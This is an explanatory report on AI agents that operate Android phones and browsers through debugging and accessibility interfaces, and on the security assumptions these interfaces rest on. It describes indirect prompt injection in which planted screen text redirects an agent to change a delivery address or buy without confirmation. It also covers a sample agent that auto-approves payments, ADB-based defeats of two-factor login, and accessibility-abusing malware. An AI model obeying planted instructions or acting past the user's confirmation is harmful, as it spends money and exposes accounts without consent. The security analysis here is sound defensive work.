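# AI agents that control devices through debugging, testing and accessibility interfaces

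## Why AI agents use interfaces made for developers and disabled people

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to reach a user's goal on a device. It repeatedly observes the device, chooses an action and carries it out. Agents send messages, book rides, fill in forms and test software on phones, in web browsers and on desktop computers. Most apps and websites have buttons and text fields designed for people, and no separate interface for agents.

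The makers of agents have therefore turned to older interfaces that can already read and operate a screen. On Android phones, these are mainly the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which lets a developer's computer send commands to a phone, and accessibility services, which are app components that help people with disabilities use other apps. In browsers, many agents use the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), a set of messages that lets an outside program inspect and control the browser. The engineers who designed these interfaces assumed the user would be a developer at a desk or a disabled person holding a phone, and much of each interface's security depends on that assumption being correct.

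### How an agent works

Ordering food is a typical task. In *The Intelligent OS*, Google's announcement of phone automation for its Gemini assistant, McCullough (2026) gives the example of ordering pizza for family members with particular tastes. The agent works through the delivery app's screens as the customer would.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that run on a host computer, meaning a PC or server that sends commands to the phone. After the user types a request, the agent gets a screenshot from the phone. It numbers the buttons and fields in the screenshot, then sends the image to the model with the request and a record of the actions so far. The model returns a single action, such as tapping a numbered element or typing a word. The agent turns this action into a command, the phone carries it out and the display changes. The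 agent then gets a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or the agent reaches its maximum number of rounds.

To order the pizza, the model might open the delivery app in the first round, tap the search field in the second and type the restaurant's name in the third. If an advertisement covers the menu, it appears in the next screenshot and the model has to find its close button. Choosing a size, adding the pizza to the cart and opening the checkout each take at least one more round.

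*Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (Schmid, 2026) describes a run in which two pop-ups appeared while the model was playing an online word game on an emulated phone. The model closed both, although its instructions did not mention pop-ups, and solved the puzzle in two guesses. By contrast, the scripts that companies have long used to test apps tend to break when someone redesigns a page or adds a banner.

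Many agents also check each step. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered nine phone agents in *From Assistants to Adversaries* and found that, after an action, the agent typically sends the new screen and the original goal back to the model to check whether the action had the intended effect.

In Google's product, Gemini does the same task by opening the delivery app in a virtual phone environment on the device and filling the cart in the background. It may pause and ask the user to take over for a password, payment details or the final order. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* calls the feature screen automation. The term covers any method of completing a task in an app by reading its screen and imitating a person's taps and typing.

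### The sandbox and its exceptions

An ordinary Android app cannot read or operate another app, because the operating system isolates each one in a sandbox. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. A note-taking app could open a delivery app, but even with an excellent language model inside it, it could not see the menu or press the button that adds a pizza to the cart.

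On older desktop systems, a program usually runs with all the authority of the person who started it, which is why one malicious program can encrypt every file its user owns. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that Android's designers rejected this arrangement, so apps are not "fully authorized agents for user actions". An action should go ahead only if the user, the platform and the developer of the app concerned all consent. The paper's list of threats includes an app reading another app's screen and an app injecting input into another app, both of which a food-ordering agent has to do.

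Android nevertheless permits these things in a few places, because some legitimate work is impossible without them.

Developers need to try their software on a real phone before they release it, and ADB lets them do so from a computer. Testers need to follow a task from one app into another, so Android's UI Automator, a framework for automated tests, can operate visible elements anywhere on a test device, including the system settings. Google's *Write automated tests with UI Automator* notes that the framework tests an app from outside that app's process.

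Accessibility services have the clearest reason to access other apps, since a screen reader that could read only its own screen would be useless to a blind person. Google's *AccessibilityService* states that such services should only assist users with disabilities. A service starts only when the user turns it on in the device settings. It can then retrieve the contents of other apps' windows, take screenshots and perform gestures, if it has declared those capabilities.

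These exceptions depend heavily on the user's consent and much less on the consent of the developer whose app is on the screen. Mayrhofer and colleagues defend a similar exception for VPN apps, which can monitor and block other apps' network traffic, on the grounds that users benefit and clearly consent. The same reasoning applies to screen readers, but it applies less well to an agent, because its user has consented to a goal and may never see the individual steps.

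### Reading the screen and acting on it

An agent needs to read the screen and act on it, and it can use a different interface for each. Of the nine agents that Wu and colleagues examined, three acted only through ADB, two combined ADB with accessibility services, and four used accessibility services without ADB. Two of those four could also simulate touches at a low level inside the operating system.

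An agent can read a screen from a screenshot or from the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and text that an app exposes to assistive software. On the pizza screen, one entry in the tree might describe a button, with its label, its position and a note that it responds to taps. An agent that reads the tree can select that entry directly, while one that reads only a screenshot has to recognise the button in the picture and work out the coordinates to tap.

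The accessibility tree is only as good as the information that app developers put into it. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined two large collections of Android screens. Among images and controls that show no text of their own, 57% had a written description in the 2024 collection and 18% in the 2017 collection. The collections cover different apps, so the difference does not measure progress over time. Text fields, checkboxes and other input controls had the lowest rate, at 27% in the newer collection, or 31% if hint text counts as a name. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because they include decorative images that need no description. Still, a plus sign that changes an order from one pizza to two may well appear in the tree as an image with no name.

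Some screens barely appear in the tree. Schmid gives the examples of web pages embedded in apps and of games that draw their own graphics, which often expose no elements. The tree can also be out of date, since a window may change after a service has read it. For reasons like these, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments. The paper explains that screenshots are available on every platform and that recent agents increasingly rely on them.

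Evidence is mixed on whether using the accessibility tree is cheaper than using screenshots. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, write that agent frameworks use the tree because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone. But the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) lists one agent that reads only screenshots as using about 1,200 tokens per step, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for agents that read text. (Tokens are the units in which a model processes its input, and their number largely determines the price.) *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) compared the same agent with and without the tree and found that it used a similar number of tokens but consistently took longer with the tree. Which input is cheaper probably depends on how much of the tree an agent passes to the model and how finely it encodes the image.

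Many designs now use both accessibility information and images of the screen. *Tactile* (2026) proposes that an agent start with the accessibility information, fall back on text recognised in the image, and rely on visual judgement where neither is enough.

Agents that use screenshots still depend on privileged interfaces. Schmid's agent reads only images, but it gets every image and sends every tap through ADB.

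### First-party and third-party agents

Which interfaces an agent can use depends largely on whether it is first-party or third-party. A first-party agent is built in by the maker of the device or its operating system, and a third-party agent comes from anyone else.

Wu and colleagues describe system-level assistants, such as Honor's YOYO Assistant, that have direct access to privileged services and can operate apps without the accessibility framework. Third-party agents lack this access. Some, such as Zhipu AI's AutoGLM, are ordinary sandboxed Android apps that depend on accessibility services. Others, such as Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and Tencent's AppAgent, run on a connected computer and depend on ADB. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the platform, which gave the agents they studied no dedicated channel for sending commands to apps, so their developers repurposed channels meant for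 other purposes. Android now has a framework built for screen automation, called Computer Control, but only privileged assistant apps may use it.

Wu and colleagues found that system-level agents, too, typically use accessibility services to read the structure of a screen. First-party agents are also spreading to more kinds of device. Gemini's automation began on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and Korea. In *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Google promises a wider set of features, including multi-step automation, for watches, cars, glasses and laptops.

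### Indirect prompt injection

Both kinds of agent read text that strangers have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a message, a calendar entry or a restaurant's listing, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never communicates with the agent as a user would.

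Agents are vulnerable to planted instructions because the model receives both the user's request and the words on the screen as natural language. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, notes that agents lack a reliable built-in way to tell legitimate screen content from planted material. Google warns its users that a planted instruction could cause an agent ordering food to change the delivery address or place the order without confirmation.

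The sandbox does little to prevent this, because the agent has permission to act across apps. The attacker's text can stay in the app or web page where the attacker put it, while the agent carries out the instruction elsewhere.

### Six assumptions

The documentation for these interfaces and the research on agents that use them suggest six assumptions about how people would use the interfaces. The grouping into six is this report's own, and the interfaces differ in how much they depend on each assumption.

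1. The connecting program is trusted. When a phone running Android 4.2.2 or later meets a new computer, it shows a dialog that asks whether to allow debugging through that computer. The Android Open Source Project presents the dialog as a protection for the user. What the user approves is a computer, and with it whatever program on that computer sends the commands.

2. Use is temporary, or confined to a test device or a separate browser profile. Google's instructions introduce ADB as a way to test an app before its release. An agent that orders dinner needs the connection on its user's own phone, next to the user's messages and bank, for as long as the user wants the service.

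3. Text on the screen is information and not instruction. A screen reader speaks a sentence aloud and a person decides what to make of it. A test script looks for a label that its author chose in advance. An agent may do what the sentence tells it to do.

4. Nothing else interferes with the connection. A phone in a test laboratory may hold little besides the app under test, while a personal phone holds apps from many companies. Zhang and colleagues found that agents treat screenshots as an accurate record of the device, even though other apps can draw over the screen and reach shared storage.

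5. A person is watching. The user of a screen reader hears the result of each step and can stop. Google's help page calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk while Gemini performs a task. Yet Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) promotes the feature as leaving people free to keep using their phones. Asking for confirmation at every step would not restore the missing attention, because, as Mayrhofer and colleagues point out, people who see a prompt for every action become blind to prompts.

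6. Input represents the user's will. Android's consent model relies on people making choices on the screen, for example when they pick an app in the share menu. If an agent makes the choice, the phone may record a consent that the user never gave. Google's help page makes users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. If a planted instruction has changed the delivery address, the delivery app may accept the new address as the customer's own choice.

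## Android Debug Bridge: operating a phone through its debugging connection

Developers use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB) to install an app on a phone from their computer, start it, send it taps and text, and collect screenshots and logs when something goes wrong. An agent can use the same functions to order a pizza through a delivery app. The phone must have debugging turned on, and its owner must have approved the computer, but the app doesn't need to support agents.

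### The path of a screenshot

ADB has three parts. According to Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, the client issues commands from the host computer, the server is a background process on the same computer that manages connections to phones, and the daemon is a background process on the phone that runs the commands.

When an agent needs a screenshot, its code starts the client and passes it the request. The client checks whether a server is running on the computer, starts one if not, and forwards the request, naming the phone if several are connected. The server sends the request to the daemon over a USB cable or a network. The daemon runs Android's screenshot utility, and the image returns through the server and client to the agent, which sends it to the model. When the model outputs a tap on a button, the agent sends the screen coordinates to the phone in the same way.

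One ADB connection can carry many exchanges at once. Android Open Source Project's *ADB Internals* explains that engineers first designed ADB for USB, which has a fixed number of data streams, so they combined many streams into one. One server can also handle several phones and emulators, and any client or script on the computer can reach all of them through it. This lets a developer use a code editor, a log viewer and a test script with the same phone at the same time. But the phone is connected to the server rather than to the individual programs, which matters when one of them is hostile.

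### What the shell identity can do

ADB commands run under a user ID called shell, which has more authority than an app but less than root, the account with full control of the system.

According to the Android Open Source Project's *How does ADB root/unroot work?*, the daemon always starts as root, then checks read-only settings in the phone's software. On consumer versions of Android, these settings make it switch from root to shell, but on versions for engineers who work on Android itself, it can remain root.

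| Action | Ordinary app | ADB shell |
|---|---|---|
| Tap and type in other apps | No | Yes |
| Capture the screen | After a consent dialog, with an icon showing | Without the dialog or icon |
| Install another app | After the user confirms | Without confirmation |
| Obtain sensitive permissions | If the user agrees in a dialog | Can grant permissions that an app has declared |
| Read another app's private database | No | No, this needs root |

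The last row means that an agent using ADB on a normal phone cannot open the bank app's database. But it can open the app itself and, if the app lets it in and does not block screenshots, capture the balance as an image.

Most of these privileges make sense for debugging. Tests that run overnight need permissions granted without someone accepting each dialog, and a developer looking for a fault in a checkout screen needs to see that screen.

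### Turning debugging on and approving a computer

Android's main safeguards apply before a computer connects. Android Developers' documentation dates them as follows:

- Android 4.2 and later hide the Developer options screen, which contains the switch for USB debugging, until the user chooses to show it.
- Android 4.2.2 and later require the user to unlock the phone and accept each new computer's RSA key, a cryptographic key that identifies that computer.
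- Android 11 and later support wireless debugging without an initial USB connection. The user pairs the phone with a computer on the same Wi-Fi network by scanning a QR code or entering a pairing code. Android 10 and earlier need a cable first.
- Android 17 reconnects automatically to a paired computer when the phone joins a Wi-Fi network that the user has marked as trusted for debugging.

In the Android Open Source Project's *6.1. Developer Tools*, Google also requires phone manufacturers to make the daemon "inactive by default", let users turn it on, and support a secure form of ADB that works with known, authenticated computers.

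These protections make an accidental ADB connection unlikely for someone who has never opened Developer options, but they do not restrict what a computer does once connected. The approval dialog has no setting for which apps the computer may operate or for how long, so the computer can send taps to the bank app as well as the delivery app.

### How agents use the connection

Google's sample agent, the program that Schmid used for the word game, works through ADB. According to *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026), a guide to the sample, the model can ask to open an app, tap, type, drag, press a key such as Home, or list the installed apps. It gives positions on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the screen size, and the program converts them to pixels. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, a horizontal position of 500 becomes pixel 540.

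The model may also flag an action, such as a payment, for the user to confirm. The sample program approves all such actions automatically. A comment in the code says this is for the demonstration, and the guide tells developers to ask the user in a finished product. ADB has no equivalent check, so if a developer copies the sample without changing that part, the tap on the payment button goes through without the user's confirmation.

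By default, the sample runs on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. The guide also explains how to switch to a real phone or a cloud emulator with few changes to the agent's code. Schmid suggests using the same loop for app testing, reproducing bugs and "general task automation", and the last of these gives people a reason to use a personal phone.

An agent's mistake can do far more harm on a personal phone than on an emulator. A new emulator has no bank app, private messages or SIM card, and the developer can delete it and create another if something goes wrong. ADB often has more power on an emulator, which may allow root access, but there is little for it to damage. On a personal phone, ADB has less power but can reach much more of value, including the codes and prompts that protect the owner's other accounts.

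Android's tools for physical test phones are also designed for expendable phones. Since Android 10, a developer can reset a test phone through ADB between tests. The reset erases the user's data but keeps the computer's key, so testing can resume at once. It also turns off features that most people would want on their everyday phone: the lock screen, automatic system updates, emergency alerts and any preinstalled security apps.

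Emulators still need protection if other people can reach them over the internet. SC Media's *New Android RAT uses worm to target exposed ADB services* (2026) reports on THost9, malware that looks for exposed ADB connections and installs itself through them. Incident reports from October 2024 to 2026 link it and an earlier variant to infections of phones and Redroid containers, which run Android on a server. After finding a connection, the malware must still authenticate to gain access. The researchers mainly recommend taking ADB off the public internet.

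### When a trusted computer runs an untrusted program

The first of the six assumptions was that the connecting program is trusted. In *Mobile Login Bridge*, a 2024 conference paper from Texas A&M University, Mahdad and Saxena tested what happens when it is not. They studied two-factor login, in which a person enters a password and then shows that they have their phone, for example by typing a code from a text message or tapping "Approve" on a notification.

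Mahdad and Saxena wrote a program that used standard ADB functions to tap, type and take screenshots, and tried it on three phones running Android 9, 11 and 14. They assumed that USB debugging was already on and that the attacker knew the phone's PIN and, for the two-factor tests, the username and password. They considered attacks from malware on a computer that the phone already trusted, where no approval dialog would appear, and from a malicious public charging port, where the user would have to accept the dialog.

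The program defeated every type of two-factor login the researchers tested, with one partial exception. It approved notifications, including those that ask the user to pick a matching number, and obtained one-time codes from text messages and authenticator apps. It also got past the security keys built into phones, except on Pixel phones when the login began on another device. In that case the user must press the volume button, which is wired directly to the phone's security chip, so a simulated press does not reach the chip. When the login began on the Pixel itself, the screen-lock PIN was enough.

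A program with the PIN could also get to passwords saved in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Opera, because all four browsers relied on the screen lock to protect them. None of the ten popular finance, shopping and cryptocurrency wallet apps that Mahdad and Saxena examined blocked screenshots. None of the anti-malware apps they tried detected their program, although five warned that USB debugging was on.

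This attack has demanding conditions, and knowing the PIN is probably the hardest to meet. Debugging must also be on. Mahdad and Saxena cite a 2017 survey in which 16.3% of users always had it on and 41.9% did not know whether it was on. But someone who runs an ADB-based agent on their own phone has already turned debugging on. They have also authorized a computer that may hold games, browser extensions and the agent's own third-party code. An attacker who gets a program onto that computer does not need to trick the user into approving anything on the phone. If the agent is meant to work while its owner is asleep, it may also need the PIN, which would then be stored somewhere the attacker could look.

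Mahdad and Saxena recommend that login services check for a fingerprint or face, with no option to use a PIN instead, or use a physical button wired to a security chip. They also recommend that authenticator apps block screenshots during login approval and make users open the app to approve, and that phones stop offering to copy login codes automatically from text messages. Their suggested fallback, visual puzzles, now looks like the weakest remedy, because Schmid's agent could solve a word game by reading the colours of its tiles. A fingerprint check would stop the user's own agent as well as the attacker's program, which is probably the right result for a bank transfer.

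Interference can also come from the phone's side of the connection. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on ADB-based agents, covered in a later section, include examples.

### From a temporary connection to a standing one

The second assumption was that people would use the debugging connection only temporarily or on a test device. Wireless debugging used to encourage this because it was inconvenient. Android Authority's *Google is finally fixing the most annoying thing about wireless ADB* (2025) describes how it turned itself off after a period of inactivity, so developers constantly had to turn it back on.

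Android 17 removed much of that inconvenience. The daemon now automatically turns wireless debugging off when it detects an untrusted network and turns it on again when the phone returns to one that the user has allowed. Jenkins, Eid and Sanglard (2026), in *Introducing Fast and Reliable Wireless Debugging with Android Debug Bridge (ADB) Wi-Fi*, report that the success rate of automatic connections rose by 32%.

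Google made these changes for developers, and they are an improvement for a spare test phone. Someone using an agent would want them for a different reason: a service that orders dinner is not much use if it has to be re-enabled every evening. Pairing lasts until the user removes the computer or revokes all debugging approvals. If someone tried an agent for a weekend and forgot about it, their phone could still accept commands from that computer months later.

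Leaving the connection on most of the time also gives attackers longer to exploit any flaw in the approval process. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0073* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a logic error in the check that wireless debugging uses to authenticate a computer. On Android 14, 15 and 16, a nearby attacker could have run commands as the shell user without the phone's owner doing anything. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. runZero's *Latest Android ADB vulnerability* lists phones as affected if their security patch level is earlier than 1 May 2026, so the remedy is to install the update.

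Owners who still want an ADB-based agent can limit the risk by running it on an emulator or a spare phone that holds only the accounts it needs. On a personal phone, they can add a wireless debugging switch to the quick settings panel, turn wireless debugging off after each task, and revoke access for computers they no longer use. These precautions all depend on the owner remembering to take them.

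### What the privileges are worth to criminals

RedHook is malware that steals from phone owners. It is not an AI agent, and it is relevant here only because it shows the value of shell privileges. The security company Group-IB described a new version in July 2026 in *RedHook Returns with a Dangerous Upgrade*. RedHook's operators previously targeted people in Vietnam and now also target users in Indonesia. They pose as officials or support staff and persuade people to install a fake government or banking app and give it accessibility permission, which the next section covers.

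RedHook uses that permission to turn on wireless debugging and pair the phone with itself, so it does not need a computer. Group-IB found no exploit of a software flaw. Wireless pairing is designed for a person to read a code on one device and enter it on another, but RedHook does both on the victim's phone.

Accessibility permission already let the RedHook malware read the screen and tap buttons, but its makers added shell access so it could do more. According to Group-IB, shell access lets RedHook install and remove apps silently, grant itself sensitive permissions, change protected settings and capture the screen without Android's usual consent dialog. The malware can also restore this access within seconds of a restart.

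Group-IB had not seen malware use wireless debugging in this way before, but the technique has since become more common. *TZRat Android malware turns on developer mode to spy on screens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found another example, TZRat, on phones in Romania and the United Arab Emirates. ESET names four other malware families that pair a phone with itself, including RedHook and THost9. When TZRat reaches a screen it cannot handle, it sends the details to its operators' server and acts on the reply. ESET suspects that an AI model writes these replies but has no evidence of this.

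ThaiCERT's *RedHook Android Malware Uses Wireless ADB to Control Infected Devices* (2026) advises people to install apps only from Google Play or other trusted sources and to be especially careful about granting accessibility permission. It advises anyone who finds wireless debugging unexpectedly switched on to turn it off, remove any pairing they do not recognise and uninstall suspicious apps. Zorz adds that TZRat leaves a visible entry in the phone's list of paired devices. For most people, finding Developer options switched on would be a warning, but someone who uses an ADB-based agent would expect them to be on and would have to notice an unfamiliar pairing in the list.

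## Android accessibility services: reading and operating other apps

An accessibility service runs on the phone itself, so an agent that uses one can work without a host computer or a debugging connection. Screen readers for blind people must be able to read other apps and press their buttons, which is much the same access that a criminal needs to steal money from someone's bank account.

### How a screen reader works

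Suppose a blind customer opens her bank's app while TalkBack, Android's screen reader, is running. TalkBack gets the contents of the login page as an accessibility tree. A simplified tree for an invented login page could look like this:

```
Window: "Example Bank"
  Login form
    Image           description: "Example Bank logo"
    Text field      hint: "Email address"   text: empty      editable
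    Password field  hint: "Password"        text: withheld   editable
    Image button    description: none                        clickable
    Checkbox        text: "Remember me"     not ticked       clickable
    Button          text: "Log in"                           clickable
```

Each line is an element, and the indentation shows which elements contain others. A real tree also records each element's position on the screen. The image button with no description is an eye symbol that reveals the password. A sighted customer would recognise it, but a blind customer using TalkBack would hear only that there is a button.

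*Create an accessibility service*, from Android Developers, explains that Android notifies a service when something it has registered for happens, such as a button click or a move to another field. This means TalkBack doesn't have to keep rereading the page to notice changes. From the notification, called an event, the service can find the element that changed and then look through the rest of the tree. A busy page can produce many events in quick succession, so a service can set a minimum interval between them. Google describes this interval as a way to judge when the screen has settled, and an agent can use it to avoid acting on a page that is still loading.

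When the customer moves to "Log in" and double-taps, TalkBack sends Android a request to click that element and doesn't need its coordinates. If she uses a voice control service, she can dictate her email address and the service enters it directly in the field. Services can also go back, return to the home screen, open the notifications or lock the phone. They can use gestures to tap or swipe at any point on the screen.

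An agent reads the tree and acts through the same functions, with a model in place of the customer.

### One permission for nearly every app

To turn on a service, the user opens the accessibility settings, selects the service and accepts a warning about what it can do. Android does not ask which apps the service may read. This makes sense for a screen reader, because a blind person who had to approve each app separately would hear nothing in a newly installed app until they approved it.

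A service's developer can limit it to named apps, but the user cannot. *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive* (Huang, Backes and Bugiel, 2021; "A11y" is short for accessibility) examined how often developers do this in 95 apps, some of which contained more than one service. All eight services in apps for disabled people received events from every app on the phone, as did 49 of the 57 services in malware and 24 of the 36 in apps the researchers classed as utilities, such as password managers and automation tools.

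The permission also gives an app access to information that Android normally protects with separate permissions. Even without permission to read contacts, the app can read the names on the screen when the Contacts app is open.

Android withholds the text of password fields from accessibility services, as Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues explain in *Cloak and Dagger* (2017), but this protection has gaps. The 2019 study *AccessiLeaks* found that enabling a service left 72% of the top finance apps and 80% of the top social media apps open to eavesdropping, which could expose logins and passwords.

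Setting up an agent can make the user's decision to enable an accessibility service less deliberate. Mobilerun (formerly DroidRun), an open-source framework for phone agents, uses a companion phone app called Portal. According to Mobilerun's *Device Setup*, one command installs Portal and then either enables its accessibility service or opens the settings so the user can approve it. If the command enables the service directly, the user may never see Android's warning.

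### What an app can withhold

Until recently, an app developer who wanted to hide a field from malicious services had to hide it from screen readers too. A bank could mark its account number field as unimportant for accessibility, but then a blind customer might not be able to check the number. Huang and colleagues note that a malicious service could ignore the marking.

A newer setting, accessibilityDataSensitive, lets developers restrict access to part of a screen to services that have declared themselves accessibility tools. If the bank applied it to the whole login form, TalkBack could still read the form and press "Log in", but a general-purpose agent could do neither.

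The setting dates from at least Android 14 (API level 34), according to *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveYes Field* in Microsoft's documentation for developers who build Android apps with its tools, although Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security* presents it as a defence in Android 16. Developers may be using it without knowing, because Microsoft's *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveAuto Field* says that elements inherit the protection from the part of the screen that contains them. Elements also get it automatically if they use an older safeguard that rejects taps while another app's window covers them.

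The setting has several limits:

- Developers have to apply it to each sensitive screen. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *DVa*, tested 11 leading authenticator apps on an Android 14 phone. Only two hid their login codes from an untrusted service. The setting was fairly new then, so more apps may use it now.
- It relies on services declaring their purpose honestly. Xu and colleagues expected malware to get through Google Play's review by loading harmful code after approval. Google has since said that Play Protect, its malware scanner, will also block falsely declared services on users' phones.
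- Blocking screenshots takes a different setting, which marks a whole window as secure. If a service tries to capture a secure window, Android returns an error.

Some companies built their own protection against malicious services. Revolut, a financial app, wrote custom code that it now plans to replace gradually with Android's setting. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, asks customers to shake the phone before its app will work alongside an untrusted service. Software cannot easily imitate a shake, but some people with limited movement cannot shake a phone.

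These measures leave most of the control with individual app developers. Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, according to heise online's *Android 17*. A later section explains how.

### Why agents use the tree, and where it fails

Deivasigamani and colleagues found that Mobilerun and another open-source framework, Mobile-Use, rely mainly on the accessibility tree and supplement it with screenshots. They do this for reliability and cost. On the bank's login page, for example, the model can pick "Log in" by name.

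Mobilerun's Portal app extracts the accessibility tree, reports which page is open and whether the keyboard is showing, and carries out taps, swipes and typing. Mobilerun can run with or without screenshots. *Coati* (2026) describes an agent that is an Android app and uses an accessibility service to read the screen and act on it. The agent can display its progress on top of other apps so that the user can pause or stop it, and it leaves permission and installation dialogs to the user.

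Minitap, the company behind Mobile-Use, warns that its agent has limited effectiveness with games because they provide no accessibility data. For games, drawn canvases and web content without labels, *Coati* falls back on a fast model that converts the screenshot into a list of elements, which takes about one to two thousand output tokens each time. An agent that spends much of its time in such apps therefore loses much of the saving from using the accessibility tree.

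Buttons and images are labelled no more often in highly rated apps than in poorly rated ones. In the 2017 collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions for 17.6% of the elements that needed one, compared with 19.4% in apps rated below 3.5.

Tests of agents may understate the problem of poor labelling. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, in the recorded tasks in their 2024 collection, tappable graphics without text that people pressed had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than those they didn't press on the same screens. An agent tested on those tasks would therefore use buttons that are better labelled than those in the apps overall.

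*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much screenshots add. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, tried 75 everyday tasks in 25 apps, including Calendar, Maps, Spotify and Instagram. Each model tried each task once with the tree alone and once with the tree and a screenshot, making 300 trials. Success rates were similar, but slightly higher with screenshots. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may benefit more from screenshots. The study did not test screenshots alone, so it does not show whether an agent could work without the tree.

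According to Minitap's *New improvements to mobile-use are out*, its Mobile-Use agent now sends a screenshot with the tree at every step, because it had been making assumptions and inconsistent decisions. Mobile-Use has since completed every task in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on which people succeed about 80% of the time. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) attributes 21 percentage points of Mobile-Use's performance to dividing the work among six specialised agents, 7 to verifying actions and 9 to detecting when the agent is stuck in a loop. These gains are far larger than the one Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found from adding screenshots. For an agent that already has the tree, better planning and checking will probably help more than an extra image.

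Sending a model the accessibility tree instead of a screenshot also helps keep photographs private, but it does less to protect conversations because the tree contains the text of messages. The tree can also include elements that are hidden or off the screen, which a screenshot would not show. Attackers can plant instructions in hidden elements, which a later section covers.

### How researchers tested the permission

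Assumption 1 was that the connecting program is trusted. For an accessibility service, this means the user knowingly turned it on and it does what they expect. Researchers found problems with both parts years before language models could operate a phone.

Few popular apps used the permission for its stated purpose. Among 4,455 top apps on Google Play, Fratantonio and colleagues found 24 with accessibility services, and none was purely for disabled people. Most were security products such as password managers and antivirus apps. Android's accessibility framework did not restrict what apps could use it for, which *Kindness is a Risky Business*, a 2019 study, listed as a basic design flaw.

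Fratantonio and colleagues also tested whether users would notice an attack. Their app used an accessibility service to operate the phone and drew over other apps to hide what it was doing. At the time, Android automatically granted apps from Google Play permission to draw over other apps. Twenty people tried the app and then logged in to Facebook with a test account. The app tricked them into enabling its accessibility service, stole the password and installed a second app with every permission. None of them suspected anything, and none could identify anything unusual even after the researchers told them about the attack.

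The researchers proposed letting app developers mark security-sensitive elements and having Android restrict other apps whenever a marked element is on the screen. The accessibilityDataSensitive setting does part of this. The researchers also urged Google to stop granting the drawing permission automatically.

Agents can have good reasons to request the same two permissions. Mobilerun instructs users to let Portal display over other apps, and *Coati* uses this ability for its pause and stop controls. Users therefore cannot tell from these requests alone whether an app is an agent or malware.

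Huang and colleagues compared how malware, utility apps and apps for disabled people use Android's accessibility functions, and found no reliable difference in which functions they used. Android would therefore have trouble identifying malware from those functions alone. For example, an app that lets someone control a phone with head movements finds and presses buttons, as does malware that secretly installs other apps. The apps differed in what triggered each action and where the data went. A screen reader sends text to the loudspeaker when the user touches something, while spyware sends it over the internet without the user asking.

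Huang and colleagues therefore proposed splitting each accessibility app into separate sandboxed parts. The part that reads the screen could pass text to a part that speaks it aloud, but neither could send the text over the internet. They adapted TalkBack and a face-controlled mouse to this design, which added about 8 and 14 milliseconds per operation, respectively, too little for a person to notice.

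An AI agent would fit badly into this scheme. Most agents send the contents of the screen to a model on a remote server and press buttons according to its reply, so they need both internet access and control, which the scheme keeps apart. Huang and colleagues acknowledged a similar difficulty with utility apps that automate sequences of taps, because these apps may look too much like malware. Running the model on the phone would remove the need to send data off it, but the agent would still press buttons that the user had not individually chosen.

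Xu and colleagues later rebuilt a version of this defence and tested it on Android 13 with 14 malware samples. They observed 28 harmful behaviours without the defence and 17 with it. The defence stopped all recording of screen contents, but some samples could still navigate because they pressed fixed positions without reading the screen. Huang and colleagues had warned that such "blind" taps would be hard to stop.

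### Banking malware

Criminals have used accessibility services on a large scale. Xu and colleagues analysed 9,850 malware samples from late 2022 that requested accessibility permission, and identified 215 apps that the malware targeted, including 159 banking apps. Only five were authenticator apps, but 70% of the samples with identifiable targets attacked them, probably because a stolen password is worth more with the matching login code. The full list may be longer, since 4,614 of the samples depended on criminals' servers that no longer responded.

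Malware that gains accessibility access often uses it to stop the user from revoking it. Xu and colleagues found that 92% of their samples could do this and 89% could turn off Play Protect. This weakens the main safeguard in Android's design, because a user who realizes they granted access by mistake may not be able to turn the service off.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, catalogues the methods that attackers use. MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017), last updated in May 2026, lists eight malware families:

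- Anubis taps the screen without the victim's knowledge and prevents its own removal.
- Chameleon switches the phone from fingerprint or face unlocking to a PIN, and gives itself further permissions.
- CherryBlos and Crocodilus steal from cryptocurrency wallets.
- DocSwap records what the victim types.
- FluBot steals passwords and spreads by text message.
- GodFather steals one-time codes from Google Authenticator.
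- VajraSpy intercepts WhatsApp and Signal messages.

Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes two new malware families: DroidLock, which steals personal data before demanding a ransom, and Albiriox, which gives attackers remote control of the phone.

MITRE advises people to check their phone's settings to see which apps have accessibility access. It suggests that security teams look for services that receive events from many apps, reasoning that a single-purpose assistive tool would not. This test would likely produce false alarms, because every service for disabled people in the sample that Huang and colleagues studied monitored all apps. A general-purpose agent would probably trigger it too.

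### Malware that uses a language model

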